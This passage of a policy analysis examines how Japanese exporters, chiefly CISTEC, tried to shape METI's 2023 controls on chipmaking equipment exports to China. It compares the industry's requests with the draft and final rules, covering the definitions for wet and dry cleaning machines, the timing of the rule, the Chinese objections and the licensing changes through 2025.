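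This preference weakens the usual argument that industry must have wanted delay. Exporters already had to deal with American rules, and a Japanese control might have freed them from some of those rules. But individual toolmakers may have had different interests from CISTEC, which represents exporters in many industries. A company whose machines fell outside US jurisdiction still gained from every month without a Japanese licence requirement.

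### How the draft compared with these requests

The table sets the draft of 31 March beside the requests that CISTEC made in January 2023.

| CISTEC's request | METI's draft |
|---|---|
| Define controlled goods clearly | List of 23 items with technical specifications |
| Rely less on end-use controls | No new end-use control |
| Give exporters advance notice | Comment period and a planned start in July |
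| Publish the names of buyers of concern | No names |
| Take care over technology already in use | Tools already on the market included |

The published list is the closest match. A toolmaker could tell whether it needed a licence by comparing its machine with METI's specifications, without investigating the customer's factory. One entry covers machines that use plasma to deposit a carbon hard mask, a layer that resists etching, if the film is more than 100 nanometres thick and has a stress below 450 megapascals. The exporter's own engineers can measure both. Entries like this still take work to apply, which was CISTEC's other concern.

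METI had its own reason to choose a list. Nakagawa and Zhang noted in April 2023 that end-use or end-user controls were thought to require an amendment to the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act or the cabinet order beneath it. To introduce a list, METI only had to amend its own ordinance. This difference could explain both why METI avoided the end-use control that exporters disliked and why it did not publish the names they wanted.

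The draft also did not ban exports outright, whereas US officials would normally refuse licences under their end-use control. This difference clearly benefited companies on paper, but how much they gained depended on METI's later decisions. Kazunori Ito, an analyst at Morningstar, said at the time that refusing every application would be a blow to Japanese toolmakers, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Japan tightens chip gear exports as U.S. seeks to contain China* (2023).

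The easy licensing for 42 destinations fits SEAJ's 2020 wish for light treatment of allies, but it is poor evidence of lobbying because METI had set up the underlying arrangement in October 2022. CISTEC's comments of 28 April praised the easy licensing, the list format and METI's apparent focus on chokepoints. This praise shows that exporters liked these choices, but it doesn't show that they had proposed them.

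The main evidence that companies did not succeed in narrowing the draft is the range of equipment it covered. Bloomberg's report, carried by The Spokesman-Review, called the range "broader-than-expected". The list included etching tools capable of making chips at 14 and 16 nanometres. Shares in Tokyo Electron, Screen, Nikon and Lasertec all gave up some of their gains that day. However, "broader-than-expected" compares the draft only with what outsiders expected. METI has not published any earlier version of the list, so companies may have had items removed from a longer one.

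### Did the rule come late?

If companies had slowed the rule, some step should have taken longer than Japanese procedure or the diplomacy can explain. These are the main intervals:

| Step | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| US controls to Japanese draft | 7 October 2022 to 31 March 2023 | 175 |
| Reported three-country deal to Japanese draft | 27 January to 31 March 2023 | 63 |
| Public comment period | 31 March to 29 April 2023 | 29 |
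| End of comments to final rule | 29 April to 23 May 2023 | 24 |
| Final rule to entry into force | 23 May to 23 July 2023 | 61 |

The 29-day comment period was ordinary. That same month, the finance ministry and others also allowed 29 days, from 9 March to 7 April, for comments on a change to investment screening under the same Act, according to Sakurada, Owada and Yoshii (2023). METI then took just over three weeks to consider the comments and issue the rule. Jiji Press' *半導体規制、7月23日施行 対中輸出を念頭* (2023) reported the final text on the day METI promulgated it and described Japan as aligning with the United States. The rule took effect in July, as METI had planned when it published the draft, so the comments did not gain companies any extra time.

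Once it had a draft, Japan moved much more slowly than the United States to bring its controls into force. CISTEC complained in January that the American restrictions had taken effect on the day of their announcement or very soon after. Japanese exporters had 114 days between the draft and the start of the new licence requirement, and the rule took effect more than nine months after the first US controls. They could use that time to ship machines that would later need a licence. But the usual comment period and two months' notice accounted for most of the 114 days. Washington could also be slow, taking more than a year to announce its next major revision of the October 2022 rules, on 17 October 2023, according to Baker McKenzie's client alert of 29 November 2023.

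METI could have shortened the final step, between promulgation and entry into force. At the press conference where Nishimura presented the chip equipment draft, he also announced a ban on exports to Russia of goods that could strengthen its industrial base. The Cabinet had approved that ban on 28 February, and the government promulgated the order on 31 March, to take effect a week later, on 7 April. METI gave chip equipment exporters the usual two months, which was more than it strictly had to, though sanctions on a country at war are more urgent than most export controls.

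METI moved unusually fast in another respect. It did not wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement to agree on the 23 items but said it would seek that agreement in parallel, which Nakagawa and Zhang called extremely unusual for Japan. Waiting would have been an easy way to delay the rule, because Russia is a member and agreement had become hard to reach. On 28 April 2023 the China Council for the Promotion of International Trade called the draft rushed and vague and said that METI had plainly neglected the views of the companies concerned. The council opposed the controls and so had a motive to criticise the process, but its complaint does not suggest that METI was delaying the rule on industry's behalf.

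Japan published its draft 175 days after the US rules, and Japanese procedure sets no normal length for that stage. The Dutch government took nearly as long, explaining its planned controls to parliament in a letter of 8 March, 152 days after the US rules. At the end of April, CISTEC's comments on Japan's draft still described the Dutch controls as forthcoming. The similar pace suggests that the timetable depended more on the three-way negotiation than on anything particular to Japan. Lobbying could still have slowed one or both governments in the autumn of 2022, when METI was holding its hearings and Washington was pressing for a deal, but no published record of those months shows a company asking for delay.

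## What did the public comments of April 2023 ask for, and what changed?

METI barely altered its list of 23 items after the public comment period, but the circular it issued with the final rule contains several definitions that exporters had requested, the most valuable of which concerned wet cleaning machines. On 28 April 2023, the day before the period closed, CISTEC asked for changes or clarifications to 13 of the 23 entries. For four of them, the final circular contains a definition or limit that at least partly matches the request. METI did not reword any entry in the ordinance as CISTEC had proposed.

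A match between a request and a final text does not show that METI acted because of the request. METI's reply to the comments (case 595123022 on the government's consultation website) should settle whether it did. Without that reply, any claim that CISTEC caused a particular change is an inference. METI may also have used the reply to answer questions that the final texts leave open, so some requests that look unsuccessful may have received a helpful answer.

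It is also uncertain when METI wrote the definitions. METI published a draft of the circular with the draft ordinance, and Nakagawa and Zhang noted that it already interpreted some technical details, so a definition in the final circular could predate the comments. In its comment on etching, CISTEC acknowledged that the draft explained how to measure the selectivity ratio, so METI had written that part by March. But CISTEC asked METI to define "surface modification" and "pellicle", so the draft probably did not define them. It also complained that the entries on dry cleaning and mask inspection could cover machines that the final circular excludes. METI therefore probably added all four definitions after it published the draft.

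### CISTEC's general comments

CISTEC welcomed the controls and called them epoch-making. It also praised METI for choosing a list over an end-use control like the American one. Its criticism was mostly about how Japan and its allies had coordinated.

METI had described the rule as a measure Japan itself considered necessary and said that each country made its own decisions. This puzzled CISTEC, because the advisory subcommittee had recommended in 2021 that Japan avoid acting alone as far as possible. CISTEC suspected that officials mainly wanted to show they were not following Washington. It suggested announcing that the United States, the Netherlands and possibly the European Union were likely to adopt the same controls. METI's summary of the final rule does not include such an announcement. It repeats the purpose Nishimura gave in March, which was to prevent military use, complement the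 Wassenaar Arrangement and take account of recent controls in other countries.

CISTEC strongly urged governments to agree on the contents of future measures before announcing them at the same time. It blamed the sudden US action in October 2022 for avoidable friction. The broad use of the foreign direct product rule made it look as if the United States was forcing its allies to follow, and the Japanese and Dutch governments had to spend energy denying this. American companies also resented restrictions that their rivals did not face.

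CISTEC repeated its January request for an exemption from the foreign direct product rule. It cited as a model the sanctions on Russia, where the United States had exempted 38 countries, including Japan, because they had committed to substantially similar controls. CISTEC accepted that the rule worked well against countries of concern, but said the burden on allied exporters had grown since it and other associations complained in 2020. The rule now required a licence to supply 55 Chinese organisations on the US blacklist with anything made directly with a wide range of American technology or software. The United States had no advice desk in Japan, so companies paid American law firms to tell them whether the rule covered a product. The US Commerce Department had also just imposed a fine of about $300 million for a breach of the rule.

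Only Washington could grant this exemption, so its absence from METI's final rule is not evidence that METI ignored the request.

Some of CISTEC's requests would have extended the controls. It asked for Japan's allies, and other countries and regions in the chip supply chain, to adopt the same list. It cited media reports in Hong Kong and South Korea of a surge in enquiries about used Japanese chip equipment. If a Chinese factory can buy a second-hand machine elsewhere, the toolmaker in Japan loses a sale and the controls achieve little.

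CISTEC was more critical of METI's decision to control mature technology. It pointed out that the "advanced" chips used technology that was five or six years old, and that the equipment for making them circulated worldwide without licences. In its view, Japan was for the first time listing "foundational" technology, the kind that SEAJ had discussed in its 2020 letter to the US government. CISTEC said that some companies might be perplexed because they expected the controls to affect existing business. It asked officials to explain what technical development had made the mature tools a military concern and what had changed in the security environment, but it did not ask METI to remove the tools from the list.

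It also wanted METI to speak more openly about the threat. In the comments it filed, it wrote that the rule was clearly meant to deter countries that might use advanced weapons to overturn the international order. In the version on CISTEC's website, it gave this only as an impression. Neither version names China as the target, but both go further than METI, which maintained that it had no particular country in mind.

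CISTEC again asked for a published list of buyers of concern. This time it answered the objection that end-user controls would require a change to the law or a cabinet order. It saw no legal obstacle, because METI already published a list of foreign users linked to weapons of mass destruction and Japan had drawn up a list of banned buyers for its sanctions on Russia. METI added no names in May. If CISTEC was right about the law, METI could have published a list but chose not to, which would make this a clearer defeat for exporters.

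CISTEC also used the consultation to reopen an old dispute about how Japan numbers controlled goods. METI had refused to reorganise the list by type of product, as the European Union does, arguing that each part of Japan's list reflected a particular international regime. But no regime had agreed to the 23 new items, and METI put them in the part that reflects the Wassenaar Arrangement. CISTEC argued that this undermined METI's reasoning and asked it to resume talks on the numbering. The remaining general comments mostly concerned licensing, including the treatment of spare parts and foreign-owned factories in China.

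### The wet cleaning entry

A wet cleaner has to dry the wafer after rinsing it, and drying can destroy the structures that earlier steps built. Advanced chips have tall, thin features separated by gaps of a few tens of nanometres. As the rinse water recedes, it forms a curved surface in each gap, and surface tension pulls the neighbouring walls towards each other. The pressure difference across the curved surface is roughly

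2 × surface tension × cos(contact angle) ÷ width of the gap.

The contact angle between water and the wall is small when the wall attracts water and exceeds 90° when the wall repels it. For water in a gap of 20 nanometres, a contact angle of 30° gives a pressure of about 60 atmospheres, which can bend the features until they touch and stick together. Silylation replaces the surface groups that attract water with groups containing silicon. If this raises the contact angle to 85°, the pressure drops to about 6 atmospheres. Older chips need this protection less because their gaps are wider. Even without treatment, a gap ten times as wide has a tenth of the pressure.

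The draft entry covered single-wafer wet cleaners that dry the wafer after "surface modification". CISTEC warned that officials could apply this phrase to a wide range of treatments, including cleaning with any liquid other than water. Most single-wafer wet cleaners might then need a licence, although METI's aim was to control equipment for advanced chips. The plain-language description in CISTEC's outline of the draft was no more precise, referring to machines that remove impurities after changing the properties of the surface, which could describe much ordinary cleaning.

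CISTEC asked METI to define the phrase. It also asked METI to reverse the order of the entry to begin with "single-wafer wet cleaning equipment", so that the entry would clearly apply only to machines whose main function is cleaning. It also asked whether a cleaning unit built into another kind of machine would count.

METI met the first request by limiting surface modification to silylation in the final circular. It kept the original word order in the final ordinance, and neither text deals with built-in cleaning units.

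METI's definition differs from the one CISTEC had proposed. CISTEC's version described a change to the composition or structure of the side of the wafer that carries the circuits, caused by ions, heat or chemicals during deposition, exposure or dry etching. It excluded the removal of particles and of contaminants such as metals. This would have been awkward to apply to a wet cleaner, because those three steps normally take place in other machines. METI's version is much easier to use because a manufacturer knows whether its machine silylates wafers.

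The difference suggests that the reference to silylation did not come from CISTEC's comments. METI's officials may have had silylation in mind from the beginning and left it out of the draft, in which case they only clarified the control. A toolmaker could also have suggested it to them directly, and METI may then have dropped machines it had originally intended to cover. The first explanation seems slightly more likely, because silylation matters most for the narrow gaps in advanced chips, which were METI's stated concern.

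CISTEC's comments do not name any company, but Screen probably gained the most from the definition, and its place on CISTEC's chip equipment subcommittee gave it an easy way to raise the problem. A cleaner that silylates wafers still needs a licence, and such machines are likely to be among the more advanced that Screen sells. But many cleaners instead protect the wafer by replacing the water with isopropyl alcohol, which has about a third of water's surface tension. A machine that relies on alcohol alone falls outside the entry under METI's definition, which the draft wording had left unclear.

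### The other technical requests

The table lists CISTEC's other main requests about particular entries. The last column is an inference from the kinds of equipment that companies sell.

| Request | Outcome in the final texts | Likely beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Dry cleaning: add detailed specifications or delete the entry | Circular limits it to tools with a separate cleaning chamber and adds two exclusions | Makers of etching, deposition and packaging tools, including Tokyo Electron |
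| EUV mask inspection: limit it to defects and particles | Circular does this | Makers of tools that measure masks |
| EUV mask inspection: add an accuracy threshold | None added | Lasertec |
| EUV pellicles: define the term | Circular does this | Suppliers of pellicles and their materials |
| Barrier films: cover only films with a minimum share of high-melting metal | None added | Makers of atomic layer deposition tools |
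| Carbon hard masks: specify "compressive" stress | Ordinance still has "stress" | Makers of plasma deposition tools |
| Scanners: add a limit based on overlay accuracy | None added | Nikon |
| Deposition: define "bottom-up" deposition and "metal contact layer" | No definition | Tokyo Electron and other deposition toolmakers |
| Etching: define "selectivity" | Circular specifies only the test material, as in the draft | Tokyo Electron and other etching toolmakers |
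| EUV resist tools: confirm that machines also used with older light sources are exempt | Ordinance wording unchanged | Tokyo Electron |

The changes to the dry cleaning entry were probably the most important after those on silylation. The draft covered machines with several chambers or stations that use a dry process to remove oxide or contaminants from a surface. CISTEC objected that almost every multi-chamber machine contains argon or a cleaning gas. It added that chipmakers also remove oxide and contaminants in ordinary production, and that even tools for the later stages of manufacturing, such as dicing machines, plasma cleaners and machines that bond chips together, have chambers that can do this. This was the only entry that CISTEC suggested deleting if METI could not make it more specific.

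METI kept the entry but narrowed it. Under the final circular, it applies only if the chamber that removes oxide or contaminants is separate from those that do other work, or if the machine does no other work. A dry etcher that cleans wafers in its etching chamber is therefore not covered. The exclusion for physical cleaning with inert gas addresses much of CISTEC's complaint about argon. CISTEC did not request the exclusion for tools that strip resist, so METI must have had another reason or source for it.

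CISTEC had also asked METI to limit the entry to equipment for cleaning or removing particles, and to add the word "wafer" so that the entry would clearly apply only to the earlier stages of chipmaking. METI did neither, so a bonding machine with a separate cleaning chamber might still need a licence, depending on how the chamber works.

CISTEC said it understood the mask inspection entry to mean machines that look for defects and particles on EUV masks. The draft wording could also have covered machines that measure a mask's dimensions, its reflectivity or the position of its pattern. METI excluded those by limiting the entry to machines that check for defects, including particles. This did little to help Lasertec's main EUV business, because its defect inspection tools remained on the list. METI adopted neither an accuracy threshold nor CISTEC's proposal to cover only equipment "specially"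 designed for EUV masks. Either could have helped Lasertec, though the threshold's effect would have depended on its level.

The pellicle definition was mainly a clarification. A pellicle is the protective cover that keeps particles off a mask, and METI defined it as a film joined to a frame for that purpose. This supports CISTEC's view that a loose frame, a bare membrane or the adhesive does not count. CISTEC also questioned whether the control was worth having, since pellicles are useless to anyone without an EUV scanner and a factory can make masks without them, but METI kept it. The circular does not cover how to classify a mask that already has a pellicle on it, which CISTEC had also asked about.

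Some of the requests that failed would also only have clarified the rule. A hard mask film can be under compression or tension, and CISTEC wanted METI to write "compressive stress" if that was what it meant. CISTEC also asked what METI meant by growing tungsten "selectively" without a barrier film. For the same entry, it guessed that "inert gas environment" meant physical vapour deposition, in which a machine vaporises a metal and lets it settle on the wafer. It asked METI to write "physical vapour deposition" instead, but METI kept its own wording. The guess suggests that the people who wrote CISTEC's comments had not helped to draft this part of the list, though individual toolmakers could still have done so.

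CISTEC's more consequential question was whether a machine that coats or develops EUV resist would be exempt if it also worked with resist for 193-nanometre light. It asked the same about machines that make pellicles or coat mask blanks. If METI had added this exemption, a manufacturer could have escaped the control by making its EUV machine compatible with the older process. The ordinance still covers any machine designed to handle EUV resist, even if it also does other work.

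The requests for new numerical thresholds would have taken the most equipment off the list. CISTEC wanted a limit for immersion scanners based on overlay, which is how accurately a scanner places each new layer on the previous one. This could have exempted Nikon's less accurate models. CISTEC also called the existing reference to barrier films and liners too broad. Barrier films stop copper from spreading into the surrounding insulator, and CISTEC proposed covering only those with a minimum proportion of a metal that melts at 1,500°C or above.

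METI accepted none of these thresholds in 2023, though it revised the entries on scanners, barrier films and hard masks in 2024. The four changes it made after the comments describe what a machine or component does or how it is built, and none adds a number. One possible reason is that METI had already discussed the contents of the list with allied governments, and thresholds are the part that foreign officials could most easily compare. A simpler explanation is that CISTEC did not supply any numbers for overlay or inspection accuracy, and its proposal on barrier films left the minimum percentage blank. METI would have had to work out those numbers itself in the 24 days between the end of the comment period and the final rule.

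CISTEC also asked whether the rule covered a part designed to fit both listed and unlisted machines, while acknowledging that METI had not asked for comments on parts. It expected the 23 additions to lead to more exports of parts that might need a licence. The amendments to the circular do not address the question.

### Changes that CISTEC did not request

One of the narrower definitions in the final circular concerns an entry on which CISTEC made no comment. The ordinance covers certain machines that deposit films of silicon and carbon in deep, narrow patterns. The film's dielectric constant, a measure of how it responds to an electric field, must be below 5.3, and the openings in the pattern must be less than 70 nanometres wide. The ordinance does not specify where on the chip the film goes, but the circular limits the entry to machines designed for films that cover the side walls of a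 transistor's gate, the electrode that switches the transistor on and off. A machine designed only to deposit similar films elsewhere on the chip does not need a licence under this entry.

This limit may have been in the draft circular, which would explain why CISTEC did not comment on the entry. If so, METI narrowed the control before the public could comment, while it was consulting companies privately. The limit could also be METI's own idea or a response to another comment. Knowing the origin of this definition would reveal more about private influence than knowing the origin of any other in the circular, because the public consultation does not explain it.

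Several other definitions confirm that a control is broad. The entry on barrier films, for instance, includes machines that can deposit a barrier selectively, so that the metal filling a hole directly touches the conductor below. METI put this explanation in the left-hand column of the definition, which under the circular's reading rules adds to a term's meaning, while the right-hand column narrows it. CISTEC had asked for a narrower entry, but METI instead made clear that it covered this advanced technique. The circular also lists several kinds of pulsed plasma and atomic layer etching that count as "anisotropic dry etching", meaning etching mainly in one direction.

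The ordinance itself changed very little. The passages of the draft that Nakagawa and Zhang reproduced match the final text, with one apparent exception. The final dry cleaning entry excludes machines covered by the entry on epitaxy, a process that grows a crystal layer on the wafer. CISTEC's quotation of the draft also lacks this exclusion, so METI probably added it in May. The listed epitaxy machines have a chamber for cleaning the wafer first, so without the exclusion they would have fallen under both entries. The change gave companies no relief, because these machines need a licence either way. Nakagawa and Zhang shortened several of the longer entries, so METI could also have adjusted conditions within those.

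METI seems to have prepared the final circular quickly. Its reference number begins with 20230509, which probably means officials opened the file on 9 May. Japan's spring holidays left only three working days between the end of the comment period and that date. Officials could read comments as they arrived, and they could still have edited the text until 23 May. But the short interval suggests the definitions were easy for METI to accept or that it had begun work on them before CISTEC wrote.

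CISTEC's arguments were also easy for METI to accept. On wet and dry cleaning, CISTEC said the wording would cover equipment unrelated to advanced chips, and METI had said it did not want to control such equipment. METI could correct this without giving up any of its stated aims. The changes are therefore good evidence that exporters could improve a rule's wording, but weaker evidence that they could make METI abandon a control it wanted.

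### Who else commented

CISTEC's submission is the only Japanese response to the draft whose text is readily available. No comments from SEAJ, Keidanren or an individual toolmaker are known. They may have filed comments without publishing them, or they may have relied on CISTEC. The detail in CISTEC's comments is consistent with the second possibility, since staff at equipment companies are the people most likely to know, for example, that a dicing machine may have a chamber that can remove oxide. But CISTEC submitted the comments in the name of its secretariat, so they do not show which companies raised which points.

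Chinese business groups published their objections. The China Chamber of Commerce for Import and Export of Machinery and Electronic Products (CCCME) consulted its member companies and sent METI written comments opposing the rule. CCCME complained in its *Solemn Statement from China Chamber of Commerce for Import and Export*, dated 28 April 2023, that the draft covered equipment for mature as well as advanced chips. It warned that ambiguous technical terms and an unclear explanation of easier licensing would give Japanese officials too much discretion, and that the rule would harm Japanese suppliers.

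The China Council for the Promotion of International Trade, which had called the draft vague, and the China Chamber of International Commerce filed joint comments. According to Xinhua's *Chinese business groups oppose Japan's semiconductor exports revision* (2023), the two groups argued that the list included many civilian items, some of which the Wassenaar Arrangement expressly left uncontrolled. They said chips made with this equipment generally went into consumer electronics. SEAJ had made a similar argument to the US government in 2020, before Japan had its own rule.

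Both sets of comments accused Japan of breaking World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. They mainly objected that easier licensing for 42 countries and regions, but not for China, violated the most-favoured-nation principle, which requires each member to treat all others equally well. Xinhua also reported an objection based on the WTO's limits on quantitative restrictions. Japan could have cited the WTO's exception for security measures, and METI had consistently given security as its reason.

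METI met none of the main Chinese demands. The final circular's licensing table treats China exactly as the draft did, and all 23 items stayed on the list. METI's new definitions did remove some of the ambiguity that the Chinese groups had criticised, but CISTEC had made the same criticism in much more detail. It is not clear from the texts alone whose criticism led to the change, but the definitions address specific problems that CISTEC had described, whereas the published Chinese statements do not identify any particular entry.

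The Chinese government still objected to the controls after METI issued the final text. A commerce ministry spokesperson said the measures would seriously damage companies in both countries and disrupt the global chip industry, according to Chinascope.

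## Did the industry get the predictable licensing it asked for?

Exporters got some of the predictability they asked for, but little of it applied to the 23 items. Between 2023 and 2025 METI gave them more information about customers of concern, eased licensing for a few chip-plant parts and set up a formal way to discuss technology transfers in advance. None of these changes clarified how METI would decide a toolmaker's application to ship listed equipment to China.

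### What exporters mean by predictability

In the foreword to a committee's annual report, CISTEC (2024) said industry should press for predictability, clarity and equal treatment across countries as METI revised its rules. An exporter wants to know before it signs a contract whether the product needs a licence, whether METI will accept the customer and how long the decision will take. If METI refuses a licence after a toolmaker has built a machine to order, the toolmaker has to find another buyer or absorb the cost.

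The published list of 23 items made it largely clear whether a product needed a licence, apart from disputes over its wording in April 2023. But whether METI would accept the customer, and how soon, depended on how it examined applications.

Licensing can be predictable without being lenient. The United States normally refuses licences for advanced factories in China, so exporters can easily predict the decision. Japan decides case by case, which gives exporters a better chance of a sale but makes the outcome harder to predict. Japanese exporters sometimes asked for certainty even where it might mean losing sales.

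### Why sellers struggle to rule out military use

METI presented the 2023 rule as a way to prevent military use, so an applicant has to address what the customer will do with the machine. CISTEC argued in its April 2023 comments that exporters could rarely find this out. Chips from one factory may pass through several other companies and end up in phones, servers and military equipment. CISTEC expected the military to use advanced chips mainly in systems for command, communications, computing, intelligence and surveillance. These systems often need the same kinds of chips as civilian networks and data centres, so an exporter can infer little about the end use from the type of chip.

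Chinese law makes it harder for Japanese suppliers to ask customers how they will use equipment. According to CISTEC, China's export control and data security laws treat information about end uses and end users as important data, and a company needs official approval to send it abroad. China was also restricting foreigners' access to information about companies. A Chinese chipmaker that fully answered a Japanese supplier's questions might therefore break the law. If it didn't answer, the supplier would have nothing to show METI, even though the chipmaker's silence would not be evidence of military work.

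CISTEC asked METI not to demand excessive investigation from exporters, and to decide applications using information shared by allied governments. CISTEC suspected that Washington had also found it difficult to establish military use. This might explain why the United States had created a separate test based on advanced chip production, which does not depend on military use.

METI's advisory subcommittee accepted part of this argument in its report of April 2024. The subcommittee expected exporters to be unsure more often as civilian technology gained more military uses. It wanted METI to advise them actively and to share information about parties of concern. It also warned that the economy could shrink if officials demanded more than the law required and exporters became too cautious. But it told exporters to check more carefully whether their customers dealt with armed forces, so companies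 kept much of the work that CISTEC had hoped to pass to the government.

In comments on the revised catch-all control, CISTEC (2025) said it had heard of officials treating goods as military because armed forces used them, even though it thought METI's published guidance clearly limited the term to goods with a specifically military design.

### A government list of barred buyers

CISTEC repeatedly asked for a published list of dangerous buyers, which would have made the control clearer and, in one respect, stricter. Under the 2023 rule, a toolmaker may apply to supply any factory in China, whereas a ban on named buyers would rule out some of those sales. CISTEC noted that the United States had added companies involved in advanced chipmaking to its blacklist in December 2022. Some of these companies probably were, or could have become, customers of Japanese toolmakers.

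CISTEC thought a list of buyers would spare exporters the work of investigating uses. It also thought a list would suit technologies for which officials struggle to write detailed specifications, and it expected governments to control more of these technologies.

The subcommittee took up the idea in 2024, but applied it to unlisted goods. It recommended that the government tell exporters about users with a record of developing conventional weapons. Its members discussed publishing the names, as the United States does, giving them to exporters privately, as Britain and South Korea do, or combining the two. Like CISTEC, they wanted exporters to be able to cite the information to a customer as the reason for ending a deal.

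METI then decided to add organisations of concern for conventional weapons to its Foreign End User List, which had until then dealt with weapons of mass destruction. This met only part of the request. An entry on the list alerts the exporter to a risk but does not ban sales, and the exporter must still judge whether it needs a licence. The list is also part of the catch-all control, whereas a toolmaker selling one of the 23 items needs a licence whoever the buyer is. For those sales, the list mainly helps by indicating how METI might view the application.

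In June 2025 CISTEC was still asking for a single list that exporters could use for both listed and unlisted goods. It pointed out that G7 guidance on evasion of the Russia sanctions referred companies to American and European lists but not to a Japanese one. It also suggested that METI encourage exporters to consult allied governments' lists where necessary.

CISTEC went further and questioned METI's 2020 assurance that companies need not hold back more than export controls required, because the United States had since extended its rules and become less tolerant of sales that undercut American firms. In this case exporters' representatives wanted the government to be more cautious, as they feared American penalties more than losing some Chinese orders.

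### The other licensing requests of April 2023

CISTEC asked METI to consider an in-person advice desk because it expected companies to have questions about how the new rule worked. In 2024 the subcommittee called for careful individual explanations, particularly for smaller companies and universities, but did not mention a desk for chip equipment. METI may still have met the request informally.

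METI offers advance consultation on individual deals, but the subcommittee reported that some companies avoid it. When a company asks about unlisted goods, METI may notify it that it must apply for a licence, while a competitor that doesn't ask can ship without one. Toolmakers have less reason to avoid consulting METI about listed machines, because they need a licence for those anyway.

#### Parts and maintenance

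Because the 2023 rule also covers dedicated parts, CISTEC feared that METI might refuse to license any of them, even for machines that customers had already installed or ordered. Toolmakers would then be unable to maintain equipment they had sold and might have to cancel orders. CISTEC accepted that METI could not approve parts while doubts about military use remained. It asked the ministry to consider the circumstances of each contract and to agree on a common approach with the Dutch government, which faced the same problem.

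The subcommittee's recommendations on licensing do not cover parts for the 23 items, so the outcome depends on METI's decisions in individual cases. CISTEC's 56-page paper of June 2025 on unresolved problems includes no complaint that METI refuses to license such parts. This suggests that METI did not impose a blanket refusal, but the evidence is weak because the paper is mostly about the design of the law.

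The same paper describes a limit on Japan's power to control maintenance. Japanese rules can cover know-how for installing, servicing or repairing a machine if the exporter passes that know-how to the customer. But current law offers little basis for controlling work done by a Japanese engineer who teaches the customer nothing, if no part has to cross the border. American law is stricter, since it can require a licence when Americans support advanced chip production in China, even if they transfer no technology.

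This gap probably helps toolmakers keep Chinese machines running, but there is no sign that they lobbied for it. CISTEC listed the gap among the issues for the government to consider and discussed which article of the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act could provide a legal basis for a control.

Exporters also have duties that last long after a sale. In August 2024 the Japan Foreign Trade Council (2024) complained that companies had to keep track of listed goods until they could confirm that the customer had scrapped them or used them up. It asked METI for a time limit, arguing that worn-out equipment was unlikely to help anyone develop weapons. CISTEC's overview of the changes METI proposed in January 2025 does not mention a time limit.

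#### Tools that also make legacy chips

CISTEC described the 2023 rule as a considerable tightening, at least on paper, for machines that can make both advanced and legacy chips. Japan had not previously listed these machines, because officials saw little military risk in legacy chips. The catch-all control had generally applied only if METI notified the exporter. Under the 2023 rule, each sale needed permission, even if the customer made no advanced chips.

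CISTEC asked METI for appropriate treatment in each case rather than an exemption for legacy production, and METI could grant that request without changing the rule. The licensing table in METI's circular does not distinguish between advanced and legacy factories. Nishimura said METI could approve sales where it saw no military risk. This suggests that legacy orders would have a better chance, but it gave companies no firm assurance.

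#### Japanese and allied plants in China

The rule also applies to exports to factories in China owned by companies from Japan or allied countries. CISTEC asked METI to coordinate its treatment of these plants with other governments. It cited the American policy of deciding case by case for such plants, which considered the technology, the end user and the quality of the plant's compliance.

METI's table does not distinguish factories by owner, so a Japanese-owned plant in China falls into the same group as a Chinese-owned one. The disadvantage is limited, because in principle every Chinese buyer could receive the case-by-case review that the United States reserved for plants with friendly owners. CISTEC's request could have affected how quickly and how often METI approved sales to allied-owned plants, but the rules alone do not show whether it did.

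### The comprehensive request and the 2024 report

Exporters could raise these problems again when the subcommittee met five times between November 2023 and April 2024. On 16 January 2024 two CISTEC committees sent METI a request covering the whole export control system. They wanted Japan's system to work more like those of its allies, and they argued that clear rules and quick decisions would make Japanese companies more competitive. They also asked METI to put more weight on who would receive the goods and how they would be used, and less on whether exporters had classified each product correctly.

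The committees were particularly worried about honest mistakes, such as a company misreading an entry on the list and exporting a controlled machine without a licence to a customer who uses it for harmless civilian purposes. They asked the government not to prosecute or severely punish companies in such cases, warning that a criminal investigation alone could lead banks to stop lending and force a company to stop selling. They preferred the approach Japan adopted in 2009, under which METI starts with guidance and advice and can later issue orders. In June 2025 CISTEC said that a recent criminal case had made the issue more urgent.

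According to its journal, CISTEC found that the subcommittee's report reflected quite a few of its requests. The language did move closer to what CISTEC had asked for. METI's *Subcommittee on Security Export Control Policy Interim Report* (2024), an English summary, lists predictability as an aim, alongside effectiveness and transparency. The subcommittee also recommended that countries adopting a control before wider international agreement should start at about the same time. In April 2023, CISTEC had asked for simultaneous announcements.

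The subcommittee had its own reasons for much of this. It noted that METI had a limited number of examiners and inspectors, who should concentrate on the riskiest cases. But it also said that METI learns sensitive information from examining applications, so simpler procedures should not be its only goal. That is a possible reason to keep examining sales of advanced equipment to China individually, even if a broader licence might save exporters time.

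The table compares four of the recommendations with what METI did and with what they meant for the 23 items.

| Recommendation | METI's response | Effect on the 23 items |
|---|---|---|
| Tell exporters about users of concern | Extended the Foreign End User List to conventional weapons | Indirect, as the list serves the catch-all control |
| Discuss sensitive technology transfers in advance | Required companies to report certain transfers from 30 December 2024 | None, as the scheme excludes listed technology |
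| Allow broader licences for some chip-plant parts | Proposed this for pressure gauges and filter parts in January 2025 | None, as Japan lists these parts separately |
| Focus inspections on riskier exporters | Proposed a much shorter annual compliance checklist | Less paperwork for exporters that file it |

### The dialogue on technology transfer

METI introduced the dialogue first. It consulted the public from 6 September to 5 October 2024 and issued the rules on 30 October, according to CISTEC.

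If METI learns that a customer has military links, it can tighten control over later shipments of goods, but it cannot take back technology that has already spread. A technology transfer that looks civilian when the parties sign may contribute to weapons years later. The subcommittee therefore wanted companies to report certain deals before signing, such as moving production to a foreign subsidiary or hiring a foreign manufacturer. METI would share what it knew about the partner and suggest safeguards. It would require a licence application only if concerns remained.

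The first version of the scheme covered ten technologies in four fields: electronic components, fibres such as carbon fibre, semiconductors and electron microscopes. In January 2025 METI proposed adding five more, including magnetic sensors and several battery technologies, but no chipmaking equipment. The scheme does not apply to exports of goods or to listed technology, which already needs a licence. It therefore gave toolmakers no new way to discuss the sale of a listed machine, though it could affect companies that supply materials to the chip industry.

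METI's replies to the public comments show that uncertainty remained. METI expected to decide within 30 days of a report, but called this a working guide and did not write it into the rules. One respondent suggested requiring companies to report at least 30 days before signing, to avoid confusion if a company signed immediately after reporting. METI answered that this would be stricter than its draft and needed careful consideration. As with the list of barred buyers, a respondent preferred a clear, stricter rule to a more flexible one.

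Respondents also asked for written confirmation when METI had no remaining concerns. METI promised to tell companies this during the dialogue, but had not decided whether to do so in writing. It also said that it might require a licence for technologies outside the published list, or after the parties had signed a contract. A company could therefore follow the procedure and still be unsure whether its deal would need a licence.

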